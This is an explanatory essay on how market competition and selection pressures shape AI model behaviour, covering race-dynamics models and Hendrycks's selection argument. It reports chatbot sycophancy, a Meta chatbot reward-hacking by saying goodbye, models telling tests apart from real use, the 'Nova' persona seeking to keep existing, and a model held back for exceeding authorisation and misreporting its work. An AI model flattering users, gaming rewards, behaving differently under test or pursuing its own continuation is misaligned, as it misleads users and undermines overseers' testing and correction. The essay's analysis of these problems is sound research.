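# How Competition and Commercial Pressure Select AI Model Behaviour

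## How market pressure reaches a model's behaviour

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train many versions of a model, compare them and release a few, rather than writing out the model's behaviour line by line. Customers adopt some of the released models and ignore others, and developers use their reactions in the next round of training. A behaviour can spread without anyone asking for it, because developers or users keep the versions that show it.

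OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless example, in which the company's models came to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in OpenAI's ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI had trained its models to adopt optional personalities, including one called "Nerdy". The score used to encourage the nerdy style was meant only to make answers playful, but it was higher for answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The Nerdy setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". The habit then spread to answers given without that setting, and engineers later found many goblins in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5.

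### Selection and intention

A *selection pressure* is anything that makes a behaviour more or less likely to persist in the versions of a model people use, whether or not anyone intends that result. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes among these pressures the training objective and the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, copy or ban. It distinguishes them from competitive pressure, which can exist where nothing adapts. For example, two firms can compete fiercely without either changing its product.

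A developer may also state how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI does this in the Model Spec, which its *Model Release Notes* describe as a "living document outlining intended model behavior". A rule in such a document changes a model only to the extent that someone turns it into a score, a test or a reason to stop a launch.

Selection requires that versions differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some are copied more than others. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) built a toy market that met these conditions. Twenty agents, all running the same model and differing only in their written instructions, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong, and each token (a word or piece of a word) an agent wrote cost one unit. New agents replaced bankrupt ones, using reworded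 copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions. No agent learned the payment rule or how well it had done.

Over ten runs, average output fell from 309 tokens to 160. Accuracy also fell, from 37% to 10%, although the market put no price on it. The model does arithmetic better when it writes out its steps, so agents that used fewer tokens were also less accurate. Biologists call features that change together like this correlated traits. The surviving instructions included lines such as "You are a silent calculator". In a second market, with free tokens and a fine for wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. In a control run where the researchers removed agents at random, accuracy drifted up to 67%, so the rewording of instructions alone does not explain the collapse. The experiment leaves out much of the AI industry, most obviously buyers who check the answers and stop paying for wrong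 ones.

### From reward signal to retirement

A *selection point* is a step in development or release where someone keeps some versions or behaviours and drops others. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the selection points that an ordinary ChatGPT update passes through.

Market pressure first reaches a model's behaviour through the choice of reward. After a model has learned to predict text, *post-training* shapes how it answers and acts. In one phase, the model writes responses, a *reward signal* scores each one, and the training software makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI uses several signals at once, for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users. Engineers choose the signals and how much each one counts, but adding a signal based on thumbs-up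 clicks lets users partly decide what gets rewarded and weakens the influence of the existing signals.

Anthropic, the rival company that makes Claude, works in a similar way. *The Persona Selection Model*, by its researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), describes reinforcing helpful and accurate responses and downweighting harmful ones. The paper also proposes that post-training adjusts a character the model plays, so rewarding one response strengthens the other traits of a character who would give it. For example, models that researchers trained to write insecure code went on to express a desire to harm humans. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this explanation is, but it would mean that post-training normally changes related traits together.

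Engineers then choose among candidate versions. At OpenAI, they try many small training changes separately and combine them into one updated model. Changes that look good individually can still produce a bad model when combined, and only testing the combined model will reveal this.

The combined candidate goes through offline tests, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The scores are *proxy metrics*, measurable stand-ins for how useful the model will be to its users. OpenAI has since added a more realistic test, which it describes in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Engineers take recent conversations, delete the old model's reply and have the candidate write a new one. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the resulting forecasts of how often a fault would occur after release were off by a median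 factor of 1.5.

Experts also evaluate the candidate model by hand. OpenAI's staff chat with it at length, in what they call "vibe checks", and outside specialists try to provoke failures. OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that more than 100 of these specialists, who together spoke 45 languages, worked on successive snapshots of GPT-4o before its launch. Managers decide how much weight to give the judgements of staff and specialists.

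Failing a *launch-blocking test* is supposed to stop a release. In early 2025 OpenAI's blocking tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, while it used its tests for deception mainly to track progress. The Model Spec discouraged flattery, but no pre-release test measured it. OpenAI then promised to treat faults of personality and honesty as launch-blocking. It has documented more testing for later updates. In August 2026, for example, it published safety results for an update to GPT-5.6, including its first dedicated tests for users under 18.

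Ordinary users are the next to select between versions of a model, mostly without knowing it. In an *A/B test*, the company gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. One common measure of use is *retention*, the share of users who come back within a set time, such as a day or a week. These signals measure what people like or do soon after an answer, not whether the advice was good.

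Managers then decide whether to release the model. When the measures disagree, they have to decide which matters more. For the ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to trial users than to its expert testers, who were uneasy about it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it was too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Willison (2025) considered the decision to favour trial users over expert testers the biggest mistake.

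More people put pressure on this decision than on any other. Investors look at growth and revenue. Business buyers look at price and whether the model finishes their work, and they sometimes get access first. IBM's *GPT-5.6 launches, but OpenAI is taking it slow* reports that GPT-5.6 went to a small group of organisations before the public. A rival's launch can set off *race dynamics*, in which each developer takes less care because it fears losing to a rival. *Reputational pressure* works against this. It is the harm or benefit a developer expects from how users, buyers, staff, press and officials judge its conduct. Officials can also use stronger measures. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging a culture that put growth before safety, and that OpenAI was admitting outside assessors partly to meet commitments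 made at the White House.

Developers also bind themselves through a *safety framework*, published rules on the tests and safeguards a model needs before further training or release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, and requires a safety review before each move forward. Such a review can work against a trait that customers want. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's standards for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. The model was less prone to "laziness" than its predecessors, and the company's head of safety systems spoke of a trade-off between reducing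 laziness and meeting those standards, as CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports.

Developers can change a released model's behaviour without retraining it by editing the instructions it receives before each conversation. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of its models' goblin references, so engineers added an instruction against them in Codex, the company's coding tool. This changed what users saw but left the tendency in the model, and OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

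Finally, managers retire old models as new ones arrive, presumably based on usage and running costs. OpenAI did this when GPT-5.2 took over, and SlashGear's *4 Big Changes Coming To ChatGPT In 2026* (2026) covers the change. Retiring a version doesn't necessarily remove traits its successors have inherited. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often, but GPT-5.5 mentioned them more, even though it never offered Nerdy.

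### Choosing by approval: an example with invented numbers

*Sycophancy* means telling users what pleases them at the expense of truth or their interests. Suppose a developer has four candidate models that differ in usefulness and flattery, and users' approval of each model is the sum of the two. All the numbers are invented.

| Candidate | Usefulness | Flattery | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 5 | 85 |
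| B | 77 | 15 | 92 |
| C | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| D | 60 | 35 | 95 |

A developer who chooses by approval alone releases C, which is ten points less useful than A. Suppose the developer also has a perfect measure of usefulness (no real developer has one) and combines the two, with weight w on approval and 1 − w on usefulness. The combined score equals usefulness + w × flattery. While w is below 0.3, A scores highest, so the weight on approval causes no loss of usefulness. Between 0.3 and about 0.47, the developer releases B, which is three points less useful than A. Above that it releases C, so a modest increase in w from just below 0.3 can lose ten points of usefulness.

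To extend this to more candidates, suppose usefulness and flattery vary independently from one candidate to the next, each along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, and average usefulness is 70. The most useful of N candidates is then, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives κ as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. No method of choosing can beat that average, as a short proof in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) confirms for a similar model. Choosing by the mixed score achieves only 1/√(1 + w²) of the possible gain, so the average loss of usefulness is 10 × κ × (1 − 1/√(1 + w²)).

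| Weight on approval (w) | Average loss, 4 candidates | Average loss, 16 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 5.2 |

When the winner is chosen on approval alone, its average usefulness rises from 77.3 with four candidates to 82.5 with sixteen. But it also falls further behind the best candidate available and becomes more flattering. Its flattery score is 7.3 points above the average candidate's with four candidates and 12.5 points above with sixteen.

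That relatively mild result depends on flattery not reducing usefulness. If flattery varies twice as much as usefulness and more flattering candidates tend to be less useful (a correlation of −0.7), the winner's average usefulness falls below that of a random pick, to 67.2 with four candidates and 65.2 with sixteen. If every candidate flatters equally, approval ranks them correctly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that the outcome depends on how a proxy's error relates to the behaviours that selection favours, not simply on whether the proxy is imperfect. A proxy that ranks typical answers correctly can still fail on rare ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs, where the reward ranks the two common ones correctly but gives its top score to a rare third, the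 least acceptable of all.

Tests also estimate real approval scores from a sample, so part of the winner's lead is usually luck. Hu and Tang let language models rewrite their own instructions and keep the best-scoring version. With only 16 test questions, the winner's true advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. The same effect occurs in A/B tests of changes that were launched, though it is smaller in large tests.

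Meta has run something close to the invented example on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted "love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to an answer. The weights were 0, 0.1 and 0.3, while the weights for helpfulness and safety stayed fixed. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and 28% at 0.3, from a base of about one answer in a thousand. Helpfulness, measured by a separate automatic score, fell by 4% and 16% respectively.

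The chatbot also learned to earn hearts by saying goodbye. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to earn a heart, and the share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%. At the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score by cheating on a task instead of doing it. Meta's researchers preferred the moderate version, so the process did include some check on this behaviour. But they had a commercial reason to use hearts, since users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. They also proposed checking predicted hearts before each release, alongside tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, so the same proxy would be used for selection both in training and before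 release.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Outsiders never see this whole process, so claims about it rest on several kinds of partial evidence. We can use theory to work out which behaviour an incentive favours and what would reverse that result, as a change in the correlation did above. We need other evidence to tell whether the theory's assumptions fit an actual company.

An experiment can establish a cause because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest constant. Within their small market, Pilgrim and colleagues can therefore attribute the collapse in accuracy to selection for short answers. Meta's trial had real users, but it still measured heart reactions.

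Market data record what people chose when spending their own time or money, but rarely why. A customer may return to a chatbot because it helps, because it flatters or because an employer pays for it, and Meta's link between hearts and retention does not show which reason applies. A case report shows that a chain of events can happen and sometimes how it happens, as with the goblins. It does not show how often, because people write up only the failures they notice.

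Safety tests count faults under fixed conditions, so their results can be compared across model generations. Their weakness is that models increasingly recognise them. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, the model labelled traditional test material as a test almost every time and real conversations as tests only 5.4% of the time. Testing models on replayed real conversations largely solves this problem, but it is unreliable for faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages.

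Company records are often the only source on reward weights, overruled testers and cancelled launches, and the company decides what goes into them. Outside assessors only partly reduce that control. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes the terms under which the assessor Apollo Research now works inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

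## Theory: what racing does to developers' caution

Screening a model well takes time. A developer that tests a candidate for another month, or drops it because expert testers are uneasy, loses time to its rivals. Race models describe this trade-off mathematically. They leave out how language models work and treat caution as something developers can give up for speed, so they can predict how strictly developers will screen their models but not which faults will get through.

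### A single race with one winner

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out a model that much later work builds on. In it, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner builds anything, so the other teams' safety levels don't affect the risk.

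A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its *enmity* towards rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is large, teams differ so much in capability that cutting safety rarely changes who wins.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, where neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to 0.595 × 0.9 = 0.536. Its rival has the same reason to cut, and both keep cutting until their safety reaches 0.5.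 A team that then cut further, to 0.4, would again win 59.5% of the time, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.238. At this equilibrium, the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had taken full precautions.

The same comparison gives the general solution. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of races the team would have won anyway. Setting the gain, εse/μ, equal to the loss, ε/n, gives s = μ/(en).

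If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, each team in the two-team example chooses a safety level of x/2. Even the strongest possible team chooses only 0.5, and weaker teams take more risk because they are unlikely to win otherwise. If all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety Δ below the leader's, so the leader lowers its own safety to Δ/e, where overtaking is no longer worth the risk. With two teams and μ = 1, the average lead is a third, so with e = 1 the leader's average safety is also a third.

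| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) |
| Own capability, x | x/(1 + e(n − 1)) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(1 + e(n − 1))) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/((n + 1)e) |

Safety cannot exceed 1, so these formulas for disaster hold only while μ is small. If teams know nothing, the risk is zero once μ reaches en. If they know their own capability, it becomes (1 + e(n − 1))ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) once μ reaches 1 + e(n − 1). If they know everyone's, the formula gains an extra term, (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)eμⁿ), once μ reaches e. Some worked cases:

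| Race | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

The teams suffer from this too. In the version of the model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a team's expected payoff is the average safety level times 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n, where the first term covers the races it wins and the second those it loses. For two hostile teams that know each other's capability, the expected payoff is one sixth, compared with one half if both took full precautions.

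More enmity never lowers the risk, and a higher μ never raises it, whatever the teams know. Adding teams doesn't always raise it. If teams know only their own capability, with enmity e = 1 and μ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. The finding that knowledge is dangerous depends on defining ignorance as not knowing even one's own capability, and on each team choosing only once.

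Two further assumptions matter more for chatbots. The first is that safety earns developers no money. If customers pay for an AI system that deletes fewer of their files, some caution recovers its cost and developers have less reason to cut it. The second is that the winner loses everything in a disaster, and fear of that loss is all that deters developers from cutting safety. A developer whose chatbot flatters its users may lose nothing, so the model is, if anything, too optimistic about faults of that kind.

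Later models keep the trade-off between speed and safety but change the set-up. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) divide scarce resources between the two. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and existential risk rises. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can cause premature releases, especially when rivals' systems are technically alike. It also describes the opposite failure, in which firms hold back to learn from each other's mistakes and too few enter the market.

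### When developers copy the winners

*Racing to the precipice* assumes that teams calculate their best choice, but managers may simply copy whoever is doing well. *To regulate or not*, by Han (not the Meta researcher in the previous section), Pereira and colleagues (2019), models that kind of copying. In it, 100 simulated developers race in pairs over a number of rounds. Each round brings some revenue, and finishing first brings a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round. Unsafe developers skip them and move v times as fast, but with probability p a setback wipes out everything they have earned. Developers tend to imitate those with higher payoffs. A third type starts out safe and then copies its rival's last move, but in a short race this type hardly changes the result.

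Suppose the race is short, so that the prize dwarfs the revenue from each round. Let v be 1.5 and p be 0.6. Measured in units of the prize per round, and ignoring the revenue, the payoffs are:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer gets | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer gets | 0.6 | 0.3 |

An unsafe developer does better against both safe and unsafe rivals, so unsafe development spreads until everyone gets 0.3 instead of 0.5. Developers are better off if all are safe when p is above 1 − 1/v, which is 0.33 here. But safe development spreads only if it does better against an even mix of rivals, which requires p above 1 − 1/(3v), or 0.78. Han and his co-authors call the range between those values the dilemma zone, where imitation spreads the behaviour that leaves everyone worse off. The zone widens when more than two developers compete in each race, because a larger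 group is more likely to include someone who cuts corners and wins.

Punishing unsafe developers helps in the dilemma zone. It is unnecessary when the risk of a setback is above 0.78, and it lowers the average payoff when the risk is below 0.33, because the gain from speed outweighs the setbacks. The punishment must be large to deter developers. In the model, a developer caught being unsafe loses that round's revenue, but in a typical short race the revenue is 4 a round and the prize is worth 100 a round, so getting caught hardly matters. In long races revenue counts for more, so the threat of being caught does deter developers, and they can become more cautious than is good for their average payoff.

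In a follow-up paper, *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues found that rewarding safe developers can in several scenarios speed up development while keeping it safe, whereas punishment sometimes only suppresses innovation. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a review of this work, also warns against applying sanctions without regard to conditions.

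The case against punishment is weakened by how these models define "social welfare", which is the average payoff of the developers and leaves out users. At p = 0.2, for example, each developer gets 0.6 if all are unsafe and 0.5 if all are safe, so punishment seems harmful. If each unsafe developer also did its users harm worth 0.15, subtracting that harm would reduce the 0.6 to 0.45, and punishment would no longer seem harmful.

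### Whether trust and verification can end a race

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, accept in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition can make companies less careful than they would like to be. They regard this as a collective action problem: all would be better off cooperating, but each expects to gain by not doing so. Cooperation here means keeping to an agreed level of care while competing on everything else. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and her colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers make drug companies bear much of the cost of their failures.

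Let t be the probability that a developer gives to its rival being careful. Let a be the developer's payoff when both are careful, b when it alone is careful, c when it alone is careless and d when both are careless. Being careful is then the better choice if

ta + (1 − t)b > tc + (1 − t)d.

This gives five ways to encourage care: raise t, a or b, or lower c or d. Trust is only one of the five.

With the payoffs in the table above, trusting a rival to be careful can make care the better choice only if unsafe development fails more than two thirds of the time. At a failure rate of 60%, a is 0.5 and c is 0.6, so a developer does better by being careless even if it is certain that its rival will be careful. At 70%, c falls to 0.45 and d to 0.225, and care is the better choice for a developer that is at least 82% sure its rival will be careful. At 75%, it needs to be only 60% sure. Below two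 thirds, care becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change. For example, if a regulator fined careless developers 0.2 at the 60% failure rate, a developer would need to be only 50% sure of its rival for care to be worthwhile.

The history of industry self-regulation fits this. Askell and her co-authors compare the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants. The nuclear body has the better reputation, perhaps because a government regulator monitors it and can impose real sanctions.

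Two recent studies modelled the race as a game. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. For players who make the same choice every round, the only equilibrium is for everyone to develop unsafely when unsafe development fails less than 51.5% of the time, and for everyone to develop safely when it fails more than 92.1% of the time. Between those rates, either outcome can last. Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. That is a problem for any agreement, because the losing developer is the most tempted to break it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same kind of game to leading language models, which followed more extreme policies than people did. The game has no customers, courts or press, so it tests the incentive to race without most of the usual restraints.

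Real companies can also watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a stop to top speed. A safety threshold, which represents progress in alignment research and institutions, rises at a fixed rate g. Whenever the leading firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

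The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarises how dangerous racing is. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, racing and pacing are both stable. In one of the paper's examples, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. For two firms starting level at the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 per unit of current profit, while racing together is worth only 0.345. But if its rival keeps racing, a firm with a small lead gets 0.340 by slowing down and 0.345 by racing, so it races. The firms can therefore be stuck racing even though both prefer pacing together. A joint announcement might help in this situation. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing in September 2026, the heads of several rival companies voiced support.

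Verification matters most in this middle range. If firms can hide new models before deploying them, a firm that breaks the pace can gain a lead before its rival notices. Pacing then survives only if that delay is short enough or the hazard is so high that firms would hold back anyway. Information about rivals therefore makes the race safer in this model, whereas it makes the race more dangerous in *Racing to the precipice*. Teams in that older model choose only once, so they can use the information only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect a rival speeding up, and speed up in response. AI companies can clearly react to each other, so the newer result seems the better guide.

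Even perfect verification leaves other reasons to race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) distinguishes the contest with rivals from impatience and from the harm a disaster would do to others. An agreement between companies mainly addresses the contest. A company with no rivals might still hurry if it discounted the future heavily or did not have to pay for the damage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and argues, more hopefully, that self-interest alone could lead them to a moratorium. In that model, the loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W has the same effect as enmity.

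Several of these models also take the progress of safety research as given. Fudenberg and Koh fix its speed, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that all players learn about safety at the same fixed rate. AI companies do much of this research themselves, so racing could slow it, and a company could also gain by doing more of it.

Askell and her co-authors acknowledge weaknesses in their argument. They treat care as all or nothing, although companies can be careful to different degrees. A company may cut safety without realising it, and rivals may disagree about whether it has broken an agreement. Companies also may not race at all, because those that enter a market late often do better than the pioneers, and in such markets there is less reason to hurry.

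### Natural selection among AI systems

So far, developers have decided how careful to be. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that their intentions may matter less than what spreads. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for selection, which the toy market in the previous section met.

The first condition is variation. Hendrycks expects many AI systems rather than one, because companies, armies and individuals want different things and will adapt systems to suit themselves. The second is retention of traits. Developers reuse designs, data and training methods, and systems can imitate their predecessors. Retention doesn't require exact copying or anything like reproduction. The third is differential fitness, meaning that some systems are used, copied and imitated more than others. If all three conditions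 hold, traits that help a system spread will become more common.

It is easy to accept these conditions, but harder to accept that they lead to *selfish* systems. Hendrycks calls a system selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. He expects selection to favour such behaviour because people will adopt a system that only seems useful, which rewards sycophancy, and will find it hard to switch off a system they depend on. A system that gains influence and resources can also do more for its owner, who then has a reason to keep it.

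Hendrycks doesn't expect the usual sources of kindness in nature to make AIs kind to people. Animals return favours when they can expect something back, but people may have little to offer a far more capable machine. Animals also make sacrifices for their relatives, but an AI's nearest relatives are other AIs. How strong selection will be is an open question, though he expects it to be strong if systems change quickly, exist in many varieties and face intense competition.

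This conclusion follows partly from his broad definition of "selfish". A system that takes over a task and leaves people without work counts as selfish, even if it does exactly what its owner asked. The spread of systems that are selfish in this sense is not very surprising. The claim that deceptive or power-seeking systems will spread is more alarming, and it needs evidence that customers cannot detect such behaviour or don't mind it.

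The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites in support of his conditions, shows what else the claim needs. For a trait z and a rate of copying w, the change in the average trait from one generation to the next is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄,

where a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures whether systems with more of the trait get copied more. The other term measures how the trait changes while it is being passed on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two equally common models deceive users in 10% and 20% of tasks, and that developers copy the more deceptive one 1.5 times as often. Average deception rises from 15% to 16%. If developers also retrain every copy so that it deceives a tenth less often, the average falls to 14.4%. Selection still favours deception, but deception declines.

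That arithmetic supports the objection that developers could breed honest and obedient machines. Developers choose deliberately, as breeders do, and breeders have produced tame animals that would do badly in the wild.

Hendrycks gives several reasons why breeding AI systems for good traits may not prevent selfish ones. Breeding might work for a single system built without competitors, but he thinks that situation is unrealistic. Training against a bad trait can fail if the system can tell when someone is checking. A developer who removes selfish traits may end up with a less competitive product, while others keep building selfish systems. And once people rely on a system, it may be too late to breed it differently.

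His last answer is that the distinction between breeding and natural selection means little in a competitive industry. Managers have the formal power to select but little freedom in using it, because the version that keeps their company in business is the one competition would have selected anyway.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks human choice guarantees a good result, but it also weakens the original argument. If managers' choices count as part of natural selection, then so do those of customers, courts and regulators, who may reward honesty, as the fine for wrong answers rewarded accuracy in the toy market. Whether harmful traits spread then depends on what these people and institutions reward and can detect, which is an empirical question that Lewontin's conditions alone can't answer. Hendrycks thinks people can resist the process, and he urges companies and countries to cooperate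 to remove the competitive pressure.

### Characters that spread through text

Selection could also happen without any company choosing the result, and cooperation between companies might not stop it. The researcher Raymond Douglas has argued that it may already act on *personas*, the characters a language model can play. The user's wording and the model's training data influence which one appears. Users post striking conversations online, and other people discuss them. Developers train later models on some of this text, and users come to expect the characters they have read about, which makes those characters more likely to appear again.

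Douglas's main example is "Nova", a name chatbots often adopt when they tell users they want to go on existing and want others to hear about it. He compares it with an imaginary character, "Stella", which also believes it is conscious but denies this to the user and asks them to delete the conversation. Stella might be just as common, but hardly anyone would know, and little of what it wrote would reach the next model's training data. The process therefore favours vocal, provocative and persistent characters, even if no developer wants them.

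This differs from Hendrycks's argument because it concerns the selection of personas, which can spread from one company's models to another's without either product gaining customers. For example, "Sydney", the notorious persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, appeared in Meta's LLaMA models, and some users deliberately try to bring it out.

Sydney is good evidence for retention, since a character from one company's chatbot reappeared in another company's models. It does not show that provocative characters outcompete dull ones. To test that, researchers would need to count how often various personas appear in successive models before post-training, and check whether those people had posted about most became more common. Developers also work against the process by training models away from unwanted characters and filtering some outputs before users see them, although a filter aimed at characters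 like Nova could easily miss one like Stella.

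## Theory: when competition for users serves them

Models of AI races mostly leave out customers. AI providers compete for users who can leave, and economists usually expect such competition to help users, because a firm that serves its customers badly loses them. Whether it helps users of AI models depends on what the providers want, what data they hold and how well users can judge what they are getting.

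### Rival biases that cancel out

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable result, in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They ask whether a user can get the benefits of a perfectly aligned model, one built to serve exactly her interests, when nobody sells one. Their example is a doctor who consults medical models made by drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment, but it also wants doctors to prescribe its own drugs, so the doctor can't fully trust any of the models. But when one company gains a prescription, its rivals lose it, so if every relevant company offers a model, the biases cancel and the companies' interests average out to the doctor's own.

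To state the condition exactly, let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be provider i's payoff from the same action. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Some weighted average of the providers' payoffs must match the user's to within a small error ε:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The weights wᵢ are zero or more and add up to 1, and c can be any constant. Geometrically, the user's interests lie in or near the *convex hull* of the providers' interests, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

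In the simplest version of the game, each provider releases a model and can't change it afterwards. The user evaluates all the models, picks the one that serves her best and acts on what she learns from it. Providers care about what she does, whether or not she uses their model. In every Nash equilibrium, she gets at least what a perfectly aligned model would give her, minus 2ε.

When ε is zero, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose the user is getting less than the aligned model would give her. Any provider could release the aligned model, and she would switch to it. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so each provider's payoff is at least as high now as it would be if she switched. The user's payoff is a weighted average of the providers' payoffs plus a constant, so hers must also be at least as high now, which contradicts the assumption.

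The guarantee weakens when providers share a bias. In an invented example, each drug company also gains 0.2 from any prescription, its own or a rival's, because a habit of prescribing helps the whole industry. This shared interest doesn't cancel out, so the error ε is 0.1 and the doctor may end up as much as 0.2 worse off than with an aligned model. Some patients would be better off by 0.1 without any drug. If the companies share these patients' prescriptions equally, each gains 0.1 per patient on average, and none has a reason to release a model that advises against prescribing.

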